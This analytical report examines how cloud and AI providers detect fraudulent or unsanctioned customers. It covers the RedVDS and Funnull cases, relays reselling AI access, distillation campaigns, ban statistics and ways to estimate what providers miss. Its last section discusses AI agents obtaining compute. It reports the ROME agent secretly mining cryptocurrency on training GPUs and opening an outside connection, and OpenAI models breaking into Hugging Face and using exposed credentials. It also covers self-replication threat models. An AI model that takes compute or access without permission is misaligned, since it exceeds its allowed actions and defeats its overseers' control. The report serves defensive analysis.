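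Microsoft's analysts found RedVDS by studying attacks on Microsoft customers. Thousands of the attacks came from apparently separate Windows machines with the same computer ID. RedVDS had set up one machine with a pirated trial copy of Windows and cloned it for each customer without changing its name, whereas legitimate cloud providers give their machines random names. Investigators then subscribed to RedVDS undercover and traced its cryptocurrency payments. RedVDS's supposed address in the Bahamas was that of a university building that no longer existed.

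RedVDS had been in business for six or seven years when Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it had disrupted the service. Microsoft probably took much less time than that to find it. The cloned machine ran Windows Server 2022, so the shared name can't date back to 2019, and Microsoft says it watched the service spread over the previous year. Microsoft doesn't say when its analysts first noticed the name.

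A single RedVDS machine may not have looked alarming to its host. In one month, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 2,600 RedVDS machines sending an average of a million phishing messages a day to its customers. If they all ran throughout the month, each averaged about 385 a day, not counting messages to people who don't use Microsoft's services. Blocking a machine's internet address didn't help for long, because a customer could wipe the machine and get a new address within minutes. Microsoft linked more than 7,300 addresses to the service, or nearly three per machine if the two counts cover similar periods.

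Still, the hosts could have found the shared name without reading anyone's files, because each machine presented it in a security certificate when someone connected by remote desktop. A host that knew the name could have scanned its own network for it. Even without knowing the name, a host could have looked for names that many machines shared, though this could also have flagged honest businesses that clone machines.

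After Microsoft filed its civil case, it sent notices to the hosts through a partly automated system, and 95% of RedVDS's machines were offline within a week. That suggests hosts can move quickly when someone tells them what to look for. But Microsoft could afford an undercover investigation, and the pirated copy of Windows gave it grounds to sue. Microsoft also went to court in the UK, partly because a British company hosted some of the infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*. A phishing victim who reported one address would probably have achieved much less. The number of such reports the hosts received before 2026 isn't public, and neither is what they did about them.

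### Funnull

Microsoft investigated RedVDS from the outside, but it was one of Funnull's hosts. Funnull was a content delivery network, a business that uses servers in many places to make its clients' websites load quickly. In *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, the US Treasury accuses it of buying internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and selling them to criminals, who used them for fake investment sites. Americans reported losing more than $200 million to these sites, an average of over $150,000 per person.

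In Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering*, researchers at that security company traced more than 1,200 of Funnull's addresses to Amazon and nearly 200 to Microsoft. Most lasted a few weeks at most before the provider took them down, and some lasted only days. Together with Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, Silent Push provides enough dates to test how the two companies responded:

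| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | Funnull starts using Microsoft addresses |
| About early 2023 | Silent Push starts tracking Funnull's use of Amazon addresses |
| October 2024 | Silent Push publishes a long report on Funnull's use of both clouds |
| December 2024 | Nearly 40% of Funnull's addresses belong to Amazon or Microsoft |
| January 2025 | Silent Push finds dozens of the same addresses still active, and Amazon says it has suspended all known accounts |
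| May 2025 | The US Treasury imposes sanctions on Funnull |

Amazon replied that it already knew about the activity and had been suspending the accounts before it saw Silent Push's January report. It said Funnull had obtained its machines by fraud and never paid for them, so Amazon had lost money and had a strong reason to act. It also complained that the researchers hadn't used its reporting channels and that it had learned of their work from a journalist. Microsoft said it enforces its rules when it detects violations, and encouraged people to report suspicious activity.

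The short life of most addresses supports Amazon's claim that it was already acting. But if Funnull never paid, Amazon may have closed some accounts because a payment failed, not because it recognised Funnull. Amazon doesn't say what prompted the suspensions.

The dates are harder to reconcile with the claim that providers act quickly once they know. Silent Push published its findings in October, and dozens of the addresses were still carrying Funnull's traffic three months later. Providers can't be expected to read everything that security companies publish, but Amazon said it already knew about the activity, so it didn't need a public report or a complaint to alert it. When Silent Push responded to Amazon's statement, it also found another Amazon address showing a Funnull error page.

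The bigger problem was that Funnull kept replacing the addresses it lost. If it acquired the 1,200 Amazon addresses over the nearly two years that Silent Push tracked them, it was getting about 12 new ones a week. Suspending an account stopped some of the traffic but didn't keep Funnull off Amazon's cloud. Zach Edwards of Silent Push told Krebs on Security he was surprised that Amazon had caught so many of these addresses without connecting them to the same company. Charles Parks's provider had similarly suspended his accounts one at a time.

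A provider could probably have connected these accounts without inspecting customers' content, and neither company claimed otherwise in its public reply. Funnull directed its clients' websites through a few domain names of its own before sending visitors on to the rented addresses. Anyone could look up those names and get a list of the addresses. Silent Push concedes that a provider would first have had to know which names to look up, and reports that providers said the complexity of their domain-name systems limited what they could see. These difficulties explain why providers missed Funnull at first better than they explain the three months after the October report.

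The Treasury says Funnull bought IP addresses, while Amazon says Funnull never paid for what it used. Both could be right, since Funnull also used other companies and may have paid them. If Funnull had paid Amazon, Amazon would have had a harder time detecting it and would have lost less money by ignoring it.

Funnull kept operating after the suspensions. Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN* describes an FBI advisory on infrastructure that handled scam domains from October 2023 to April 2025. Part of the network was therefore still running three months after Amazon's statement, though not necessarily on Amazon's machines.

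Microsoft traced RedVDS across other companies' servers using one shared computer name, yet Funnull used Microsoft's own addresses for at least three years despite the shared domain names. The cases aren't directly comparable, since RedVDS's customers were attacking Microsoft's customers in huge numbers. That difference may explain the results, because a company has more reason to investigate a reseller when its own customers are the victims.

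### Relays that sell AI models

The market for resold AI access also serves many people with no criminal purpose. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how Chinese students, professors and developers use Anthropic's Claude, although the company doesn't sell it in China. They buy access through relays that advertise openly and often charge about a tenth of the official price.

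Some of that cheap access comes from unused allowances, discounts meant for other people or subscriptions that several customers share. Some comes from stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how much. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds free-trial abuse and chargebacks. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, so the details are uncertain, but Qian and Willison both describe relays that draw on many accounts at once. A relay can therefore serve the same customer through both paying and non-paying accounts on the same day.

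Unofficial resale usually breaks the provider's terms. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 50 of the 62 AI services whose terms they could examine restrict redistribution. Enforcement is difficult because, as Qian reports, a relay can replace a banned account within hours. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. This check can show who opened an account but not who later uses it.

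Outsiders have found unofficial resellers just by reading published code. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined code released with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used AI models through an API, 21 sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched other public code for the same web addresses and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The oldest papers suggest that some resellers had been operating for well over a year by December 2025, when the researchers took their final count.

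Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. The researchers reported their findings to the official providers but don't say when, or whether the providers had anything to do with the closures. A provider can cut off a reseller's accounts without being able to close its website, so the providers may have acted against the 13 that remained open too.

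A provider could investigate a relay by becoming a customer, as Microsoft did with RedVDS. It could send a distinctive request through the relay, then search its own records for the account that delivered the request. One test would expose only one of the relay's accounts, but repeated tests could expose more.

This works only if the relay uses the provider's model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check designed to identify the model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. If a reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the distinctive request never reaches the provider and the buyer doesn't get the restricted model. Counting the relay's customers would then overstate how many people have access to the model it advertises.

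Wu and colleagues found signs of the same problem with newer models. They tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price gave answers that differed detectably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A relay's answers could also differ because of altered instructions or settings. The researchers didn't choose the relays at random or investigate how they obtained access, so some may have been legitimate.

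### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is better evidence of what a provider can find for itself. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid these companies from distilling Claude.

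The three campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about four-fifths of them by MiniMax. That averages nearly 700 per account, or fewer than eight a day if spread over three months, which is unremarkable for a software developer. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced other accounts to particular companies through their IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other businesses had seen the same people on their services. A single request for expert data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to collect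 training data.

Some of these buyers may well have paid for what they used, since the shared payment methods evidently worked at least for a while. If so, this is a rare published case of a provider finding customers it would have refused, with no unpaid bill to alert it. But the buyers stood out because copying a model takes an enormous number of similar requests. A company using Claude for ordinary programming wouldn't have produced the same pattern.

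Anthropic doesn't say when the campaigns began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to detect them. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic may have left some accounts open to watch them, or it may have reconstructed the switch later from its records. If a provider watches accounts before banning them, measuring detection by the date of the ban would make it look slower than it was.

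Anthropic's claims about who was behind the accounts also warrant caution, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for limits on selling chips to China. It says it has high confidence in its findings, but outsiders can't check them because it hasn't published the underlying records.

Resellers make the question even harder. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House treat such networks too much as tools of a few AI companies, when most of the networks' customers are ordinary users. Closing a network would cut off those users along with the copiers.

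Relays can also keep every question and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that some relays sell these records as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is. If they do, an AI company could buy Claude's answers without opening an account or sending a request. The requests would all come from programmers working on real problems, so Anthropic's search for repetitive prompts would find little.

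### Renting chips that a buyer can't import

US export controls limit which advanced AI chips Chinese organisations can buy, but an organisation that can't import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre, directly or through an intermediary. A ban on exporting chips doesn't necessarily cover rental, because the chip never crosses a border. Where the law allows the rental, the provider's abuse team has no violation to detect unless the company's own terms are stricter.

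Some companies' terms are stricter. In September 2025, Qian reports, Anthropic barred any business majority-owned by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, including China. To apply such a rule, a provider has to know who owns its customer. Suppose a Singapore firm with a Chinese majority owner rents GPUs through a reseller. The provider's records may show only the reseller's name and paid invoices. RedVDS and Funnull were discovered because their customers harmed other people, but when a company uses the GPUs to train a model, outsiders may have no reason to complain.

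In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies collect enough information to tell whether each customer was American or foreign. According to a law firm quoted by Krebs on Security, they would also have had to report dealings they knew of that might let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider could have kept serving a customer it had reported.

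The law firm noted concerns that American providers would lose business to foreign rivals without the same duty. A year later, it was unclear whether the new administration would go ahead with the requirement. Even if it did, providers would learn little about a reseller's clients by checking only their direct customers, unless the reseller also had to identify those clients and pass the information on.

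## Measuring ban rates and detection lags

Making cloud companies identify more of their customers would burden many honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how many dishonest customers the companies already catch, which outsiders don't know. To judge a provider's detection, we would need to know how many bad accounts it caught, how many it missed, how many honest accounts it suspended by mistake, and how long the bad accounts ran before it acted. Providers mostly publish only the number caught, which can't be turned into a detection rate without the number missed. For example, a provider that suspended 10,000 bad accounts in a year caught about 95% of them if there were 10,500 in total, but only 5% if there were 200,000.

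### Microsoft's 1.6 million blocked sign-ups an hour

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft, which blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025, or about 14 billion over the year.

These are attempts, though, and a script that fails can try again. If a group wants 1,000 accounts and Microsoft blocks 99% of its attempts, the group can still get all 1,000 by trying about 100,000 times, and Microsoft will record about 99,000 blocked sign-ups.

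Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts succeeded. If one attempt succeeded for every 100 blocked, people would create about 140 million fake accounts a year. That is plausible, since Storm-1152, the Vietnamese group that sold fake Microsoft accounts, created about 750 million.

The figure also isn't specific to cloud computing. Microsoft drew its data from many products, including Azure and email security, and doesn't say how many of the bots were trying to open Azure accounts. Its claim to have stopped $4 billion of fraud attempts over the same year is even broader, because it includes scams against Microsoft's customers.

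Microsoft does give a percentage for Quick Assist, a tool for helping someone with their computer remotely. It blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connections a day, or about 5.46% of all attempts. The percentage of Azure sign-up attempts it blocks would be more useful than the 1.6 million figure, although it still wouldn't show how many fraudsters got in.

### What European transparency reports count

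The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many companies that host other people's content to report on how they moderate it. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025. Microsoft publishes separate reports for 30 services, including Azure and GitHub, so it can evidently separate Azure's figures from the rest when the law requires it.

These reports cover orders from authorities, complaints from outsiders (which the law calls notices), actions the company took on its own initiative, and appeals. Akamai, which sells content delivery and hosting, received about 14,000 notices in the first half of 2025 and took an average of five days to act, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It doesn't look for prohibited content on its own initiative, and the law doesn't require it to.

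Akamai usually forwards a notice to the customer, who decides whether to remove the content. That makes sense if someone has hacked the customer's website, since the owner will want to fix it. If the customer is the abuser, forwarding the notice mainly warns them that someone has detected the abuse.

Some smaller hosts also rely on complaints. Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers two companies that "depend on third-party reports and abuse notifications to detect misuse". The companies also mention algorithms that flag content for human review, so they may not rely entirely on outsiders. Dataweb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* (2025), which uses much of the same wording, lists 216 notices about scams and fraud, out of nearly 32,000. The median time to act on them was six hours. That is quick, but a scam could have run for months before anyone complained.

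Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* describes a more active approach. Cloudflare, which protects websites and hosts some of them, acted on 40,596 reports of phishing on its hosting services in the first half of 2025. It also acted against 82,498 phishing sites on its own initiative. Automation helped keep its median time to act on phishing under an hour. For most other kinds of hosted abuse, which its staff review by hand, the median was 5.7 days, including the time it gives customers to respond.

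Counts of enforcement actions can be misleading. Cloudflare acted on 1,394 copyright reports in one half-year and 54,357 in the next, a 39-fold increase. Piracy on its service almost certainly didn't grow that much. Cloudflare attributes the jump to work with sports broadcasters and other copyright owners on how it handles their reports.

Cloudflare then looked for accounts related to the ones in those reports and cut off storage for 21,218 of them, mostly automatically. Charles Parks's provider and GitLab both had trouble linking related accounts. Any provider's report would be more useful with a count of linked accounts.

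GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 8,829 hidden accounts among its latest statistics, where it doesn't give the period they cover. PurpleUrchin, the free-trial mining operation, could have opened that many in one to two days at its peak. The figure therefore probably leaves out most of the fake accounts GitHub removes, since otherwise GitHub would be removing remarkably few.

Payment fraud is the largest gap. The DSA is about content, and someone who uses a stolen card to pay for cryptocurrency mining publishes nothing for an outsider to report. None of Akamai's 11 categories covers stolen cards or unpaid bills. Dataweb Global's "scams and fraud" category probably refers to websites that its customers run, since the host would notice an unpaid bill itself, without an outside report.

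### Anthropic's ban counts

AI companies also face fake accounts, and some publish how many they ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as the company reported for the previous half-year. The earlier figures in this table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

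| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic gives no reason for the increase. It may have had more users, more abuse or better detection, or it may have banned the same people repeatedly. Some relays replace a banned account within hours, so one business can add hundreds of bans to the total. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sign-ups or active accounts with these figures, so we can't calculate a ban rate.

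The figures also combine bans made for different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. The figures can therefore include a student in China who wants help with an essay as well as a criminal. In 2025, the description of the figures referred only to the usage policy, but the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so some of the growth could come from a broader definition.

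A total like this can also hide the cases that matter most. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to copying by Chinese AI developers would make up less than 2% of its bans in the second half of 2025, or about 0.2% of its bans in the following six months. Anthropic could have missed them all without noticeably changing the total.

Anthropic also reports under the DSA, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. The company notes that the EU's standard template doesn't always suit this kind of service.

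### How long providers take to act

Outsiders can measure response times when the abuse is visible on the internet. The security project abuse.ch runs URLhaus, which collects the addresses of websites that spread malware and reports them to the companies hosting them. Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites* explains that URLhaus measures the time between sending a complaint and the content going offline. In 2018, the average was about three days.

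By January 2019, such sites were staying active for more than eight days on average, according to abuse.ch (2019). The average was about six and a half days at DigitalOcean, just under six at the French provider OVH, and over a month at several Chinese networks.

Hosts didn't necessarily become slower in those few months. URLhaus began timing takedowns in August 2018, so an average published on October 1 could include only sites that had come down within about two months. abuse.ch (2018) noted that some sites had been active for over three months and didn't appear in its statistics. When hosts removed sites like these, the average would rise even if hosts responded to new complaints as quickly as before. Providers' own figures can have the same problem if providers time only closed cases.

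There is no current URLhaus average to compare with these. The abuse.ch *Statistics* page describes the figures as "currently unavailable". The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page gives totals of about 3.8 million reported malware sites and more than 3 million taken down, but no takedown times.

More recent evidence suggests some improvement. The DNS Research Federation found that the companies that register domain names disabled 13% of those used for phishing and malware within 24 hours in September 2024, and 20% in early 2025. Arnold (2026), writing for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, reports that some legitimate but heavily abused networks began acting more effectively in late 2025 against servers that control infected computers.

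Comparing networks by the amount of abuse they host is hard. Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs) April 1,2026* lists about 3,700 malware addresses at the cloud host Linode and about 3,600 at Hetzner, another cloud host. But Linode's network has fewer than half as many addresses in total, so its rate is about two and a half times as high. The higher rate doesn't prove that Linode's abuse team is worse, because Linode may have more customers with outdated websites that are easy to hack.

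Outsiders also can't see what happens to a complaint after they send it. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines this using records that Dutch investigators had seized of a hosting company with a reputation for tolerating abuse. Over nine years, the company received about 1.3 million abuse reports and sent its customers just over 9,000 notifications, or about one for every 140 reports, although a single notification could cover several reports.

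The company was more likely to act when ignoring a complaint could hurt its business. Reports from organisations that could put its addresses on a blocklist got more attention than those from individuals. Reports of spam and child abuse material often led to a notification, while the company mostly ignored complaints about copyright. An ordinary cloud provider would surely do better, but if the same incentives affect it even slightly, how quickly it responds will depend on who complains.

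All of these measurements start with something outsiders can see. A rented machine that mines cryptocurrency or trains an AI model may have no public website, in which case URLhaus would never find it. The detection lag for such a machine also starts when the illicit use does, which could be long before the first complaint.

### Why known cases look large and slow

The frauds of Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks probably became public only because providers failed to stop them early, so cases like theirs are larger than the typical fraud.

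Long-running frauds are also easier for outsiders to come across. Suppose 100 fraudulent accounts open at different times over a year, and the provider closes 90 of them after one day and the other ten after 90 days. The average account lasts about 10 days. But the ten long-lived accounts produce 900 of the 990 days of activity, so a researcher who looks on a random day will mostly find those. The accounts found this way last about 82 days on average.

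This could explain some of the long lags in the published cases, even if providers catch most fraud quickly. Cases that companies publish about themselves may instead be biased toward short lags. AWS has a much stronger commercial reason to describe a mining campaign that it spotted almost immediately than one that it missed for a year.

Published cases probably overstate how long a typical detected fraud lasts, and they don't show how long undetected frauds last, because those have no recorded lag. Undetected frauds may be rare among customers who don't pay, since an unpaid bill eventually attracts attention, but they could be much more common among those who pay on time.

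### Estimating what providers miss

A provider can measure how often it misses abusive accounts by having testers open accounts that break its rules in known ways, without telling the abuse team which accounts they are. If the provider suspended 45 of 60 test accounts within a month, its miss rate would be 25%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The testers would also know when each account started, so the provider could easily measure the detection lag.

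Even if the provider caught all 60 test accounts, its true miss rate for accounts like these could still be as high as about 5%. More importantly, a test covers only the kinds of abuse the testers imitate. If every test account mines cryptocurrency, the result won't show whether the provider would notice a customer who pays on time but uses a false identity to train an AI model.

Another method compares two independent lists of bad accounts. Ecologists use a similar technique to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

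Suppose a provider has suspended 420 accounts for fraud, and outside researchers have separately identified 50 fraudulent accounts at the same provider. If 21 of those 50 are among the accounts the provider suspended, it caught 42% of the researchers' list. If that list is representative, the 420 suspended accounts are 42% of the total:

420 × 50 ÷ 21 = 1,000

The provider therefore missed about 580 accounts. This estimate is rough because the second list had only 50 accounts, and the true total could easily be between about 750 and 1,400.

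The calculation works only if the accounts on one list are no more likely than others to be on the other. In practice, both lists will probably contain too many of the accounts that are easiest to find. Suppose the 1,000 bad accounts consist of 400 noisy ones, such as miners running at full power, and 600 quiet ones:

| | Noisy accounts | Quiet accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
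| Suspended by the provider | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Found by the researchers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 36 | 1 | 37 |

The two lists now share 37 accounts, and the same formula gives a total of only about 568. The provider would conclude that it had caught 74% of the bad accounts, when it had caught 42%. It could avoid much of this error by estimating noisy and quiet accounts separately, but only one quiet account is on both lists, which is too few for a reliable estimate of the quiet group.

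If the provider mostly finds people who don't pay and the researchers mostly find phishing sites, the lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will instead give far too high a total. Before using it, a provider should check that both lists cover the same kind of abuse over the same period.

A random audit would probably work better for quiet accounts. A provider with a million active accounts could choose 2,000 at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If ten were fraudulent, that would suggest about 5,000 in total. The audit would take a lot of staff time, and it would work only if investigators could recognise a fraudulent account. When a customer pays and behaves normally, investigators would have to check who the customer really is.

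### Honest customers who lose their accounts

A provider can miss fewer bad accounts by suspending more accounts on weaker evidence, so its miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how many honest customers lost their accounts. Most of the public evidence on that number comes from appeals.

In the second half of 2025, about 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals, or nearly 11%. Bans rose about eightfold between the two periods, and successful appeals about 25-fold. The obvious explanation is that stricter detection caught more innocent people, but Anthropic may also have become more willing to give people a second chance.

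The 42,000 successful appeals equal about 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some honest people don't appeal. If those who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is almost certainly too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone with hundreds of disposable accounts. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, a nearly 30-fold range.

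An appeal can succeed even when the company's original decision was correct. GitHub, for example, may restore an account after its owner removes prohibited content and promises not to repeat the violation. It also restores accounts that it restricted by mistake under trade sanctions, or whose owners have returned from a temporary trip to a sanctioned region. Combining these cases in one total makes the error rate hard to work out.

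Appeal success rates vary widely between services. Agence Europe reports European Commission figures showing that online platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. The figures don't cover rented computing. The platforms may have made more mistakes than Anthropic, or their users may have appealed only when they had a good case.

A wrongful suspension can do much more damage on a cloud service than on a chatbot. A small company might run its website, customer database and payment system from one account. Suspending that account would shut down all three, and the company would lose sales until its appeal succeeded, perhaps five days later.

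Wrongful suspensions also lose the provider money. Suppose a stricter rule stops 100 fraudulent accounts that would each have cost $300, but also suspends 20 honest customers who each spend $2,000 a year. The provider saves $30,000. If half of those customers leave, it loses $20,000 of revenue in each of the first two years, not counting any harm to its reputation. The financial case is weaker still for a rule aimed at abusive customers who pay on time, because it prevents no unpaid bills and the provider loses the revenue from every one it catches.

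## What the record implies for an unsanctioned buyer of AI compute

An unsanctioned buyer could be a company under sanctions, an AI developer in a country the provider doesn't serve, someone returning after a ban, or an AI system obtaining compute without its developer's permission. These buyers differ in how much money they have and whether they can show a genuine passport or answer a phone call, which affects how many of the provider's checks they would fail.

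### What threat models assume

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between a person who releases an AI agent that copies itself from computer to computer and an agent that does this on its own initiative, and notes that an agent acting alone faces additional barriers. A person who helps the agent can open the account, pass an identity check and explain a large order, so the provider's abuse team is dealing with an ordinary human fraudster whose workload is an AI agent. An agent without human help has to get past those checks itself or avoid them.

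*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on work by the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that models still struggled to pass identity checks, set up copies that keep running, and get past realistic security. It put the threshold for replicating without help at tasks that take people weeks, whereas GPT-5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure is now out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says the task length doubles roughly every four months, and at that rate it would have reached about 37 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026.

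According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, warned that the next agents to go rogue will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and Sutskever thinks their security is weak. An agent that broke into one wouldn't need an account or any money. In the two best-documented incidents so far, AI agents also used compute without permission and didn't buy any.

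### Agents that took compute

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a coding agent with 30 billion parameters. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* links ROME to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. ROME's developers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptomining.

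The developers first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as an outside intruder or badly configured network controls. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote access, and neither action was part of any task it had been given.

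Alibaba Cloud's monitoring detected the mining because mining traffic is recognisable whoever starts it, but the firewall couldn't show that an AI agent was responsible. The developers learned that from their records of the agent's actions, which a cloud provider wouldn't normally have for its customers' agents. If ROME had used the GPUs to run another model, there would have been no mining traffic to flag, although the outside connection might still have caused an alert. The paper doesn't report how long the mining lasted, how much GPU time it used or where any coins went, so we can't calculate how long detection took.

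In July 2026, OpenAI models used other people's accounts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with lowered safeguards. The models broke into Hugging Face, an AI startup, to look for information they could use in the test, instead of attempting its tasks. They ran the attack from Modal, a cloud platform for developers, where a customer had left an isolated testing environment open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI also found a few cases of its models using publicly exposed credentials for accounts on other services. The models relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

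Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the models hadn't compromised the platform itself. If so, the models didn't have to pass Modal's checks on new customers and payments, because they used an environment an existing customer had set up. The attack also suggests that the survey's third barrier, realistic security, no longer reliably stops the most capable models, at least when their developer has lowered the safeguards.

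Neither incident shows whether an AI agent could open a cloud account, pay for it and keep it.

### What the known frauds would buy today

Charles Parks took $3.5 million of computing over eight months, and Ho Jun Jia took $5.4 million over 151 days. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, Parks's total would buy 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 240 GPUs for eight months. Ho's would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough to run roughly 600 GPUs for 151 days. Both men used older hardware, so these GPU counts only convert the dollar value of what they took into modern chips.

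The assumed price is a little low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 for prepaid H100 reservations at AWS. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 in late November.

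| Price per GPU-hour | GPUs for Parks's total | GPUs for Ho's total |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | 240 | 600 |
| $2.74 (H100, completed rentals) | 220 | 540 |
| $3.53 (H100, advertised) | 170 | 420 |
| $5.97 (H100, prepaid at AWS) | 100 | 250 |
| $9.52 (B200) | 60 | 160 |

Prices have also been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H100 rents up 35% since January and H200 rents up 160%. Any single price is a rough guide, because rates vary by provider and contract type. S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily price assessments partly because buyers find GPU offers hard to compare.

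Even the smaller amounts in the table would be enough to run many copies of an AI model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that two H100s can run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. At $2.50 an hour, Parks's total would have kept about 120 copies running, and Ho's about 300. At AWS's prepaid price, those figures fall to about 50 and 125.

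Neither man could have trained a leading model this way. At 40% of an H100's top speed, Ho's 2.2 million GPU-hours would come to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The main threshold in the former US reporting rule for large training runs was 10²⁶, more than 30 times as many. An unsanctioned buyer at this scale could run existing models, or adapt one with further training, but would have to get the original model from somebody else.

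### How long accounts survive

A buyer who keeps losing accounts has to keep opening new ones. If both happen at a steady rate, the average number of working accounts follows a simple rule, which mathematicians call Little's law:

accounts opened per day × average days each survives = average accounts alive

Someone who opens ten accounts a day will have about 300 active at a time if each lasts 30 days. The number falls to 30 if the provider suspends accounts after an average of three days, and to ten if the average is one day.

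The same rule helps explain the published cases. Funnull, the network that carried scam websites, was getting about 12 new Amazon addresses a week. If they lasted two weeks on average, it had about 24 working at any time. Parks allegedly had five accounts at one provider. If he used them one after another over eight months, they lasted about seven weeks each on average.

Short lags help even more when a new account takes time to set up. Suppose a customer needs two days to get a GPU quota. An account that stays open for 30 days then provides 28 days of GPU use, while one that stays open for three days provides only one. Cutting the lag from 30 days to three therefore reduces the number of accounts open at any one time by 90%, but GPU use by about 96%.

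An average can also hide a few very long-lived accounts. Suppose again that 90 of every 100 accounts last one day and the other ten last 90 days. Catching the short-lived ones in half the time would lower the average from 9.9 days to about 9.5. Catching the other ten after 30 days would lower it to 3.9. An abuse team in this position should focus more on finding the accounts it is missing than on suspending the obvious ones a few hours sooner.

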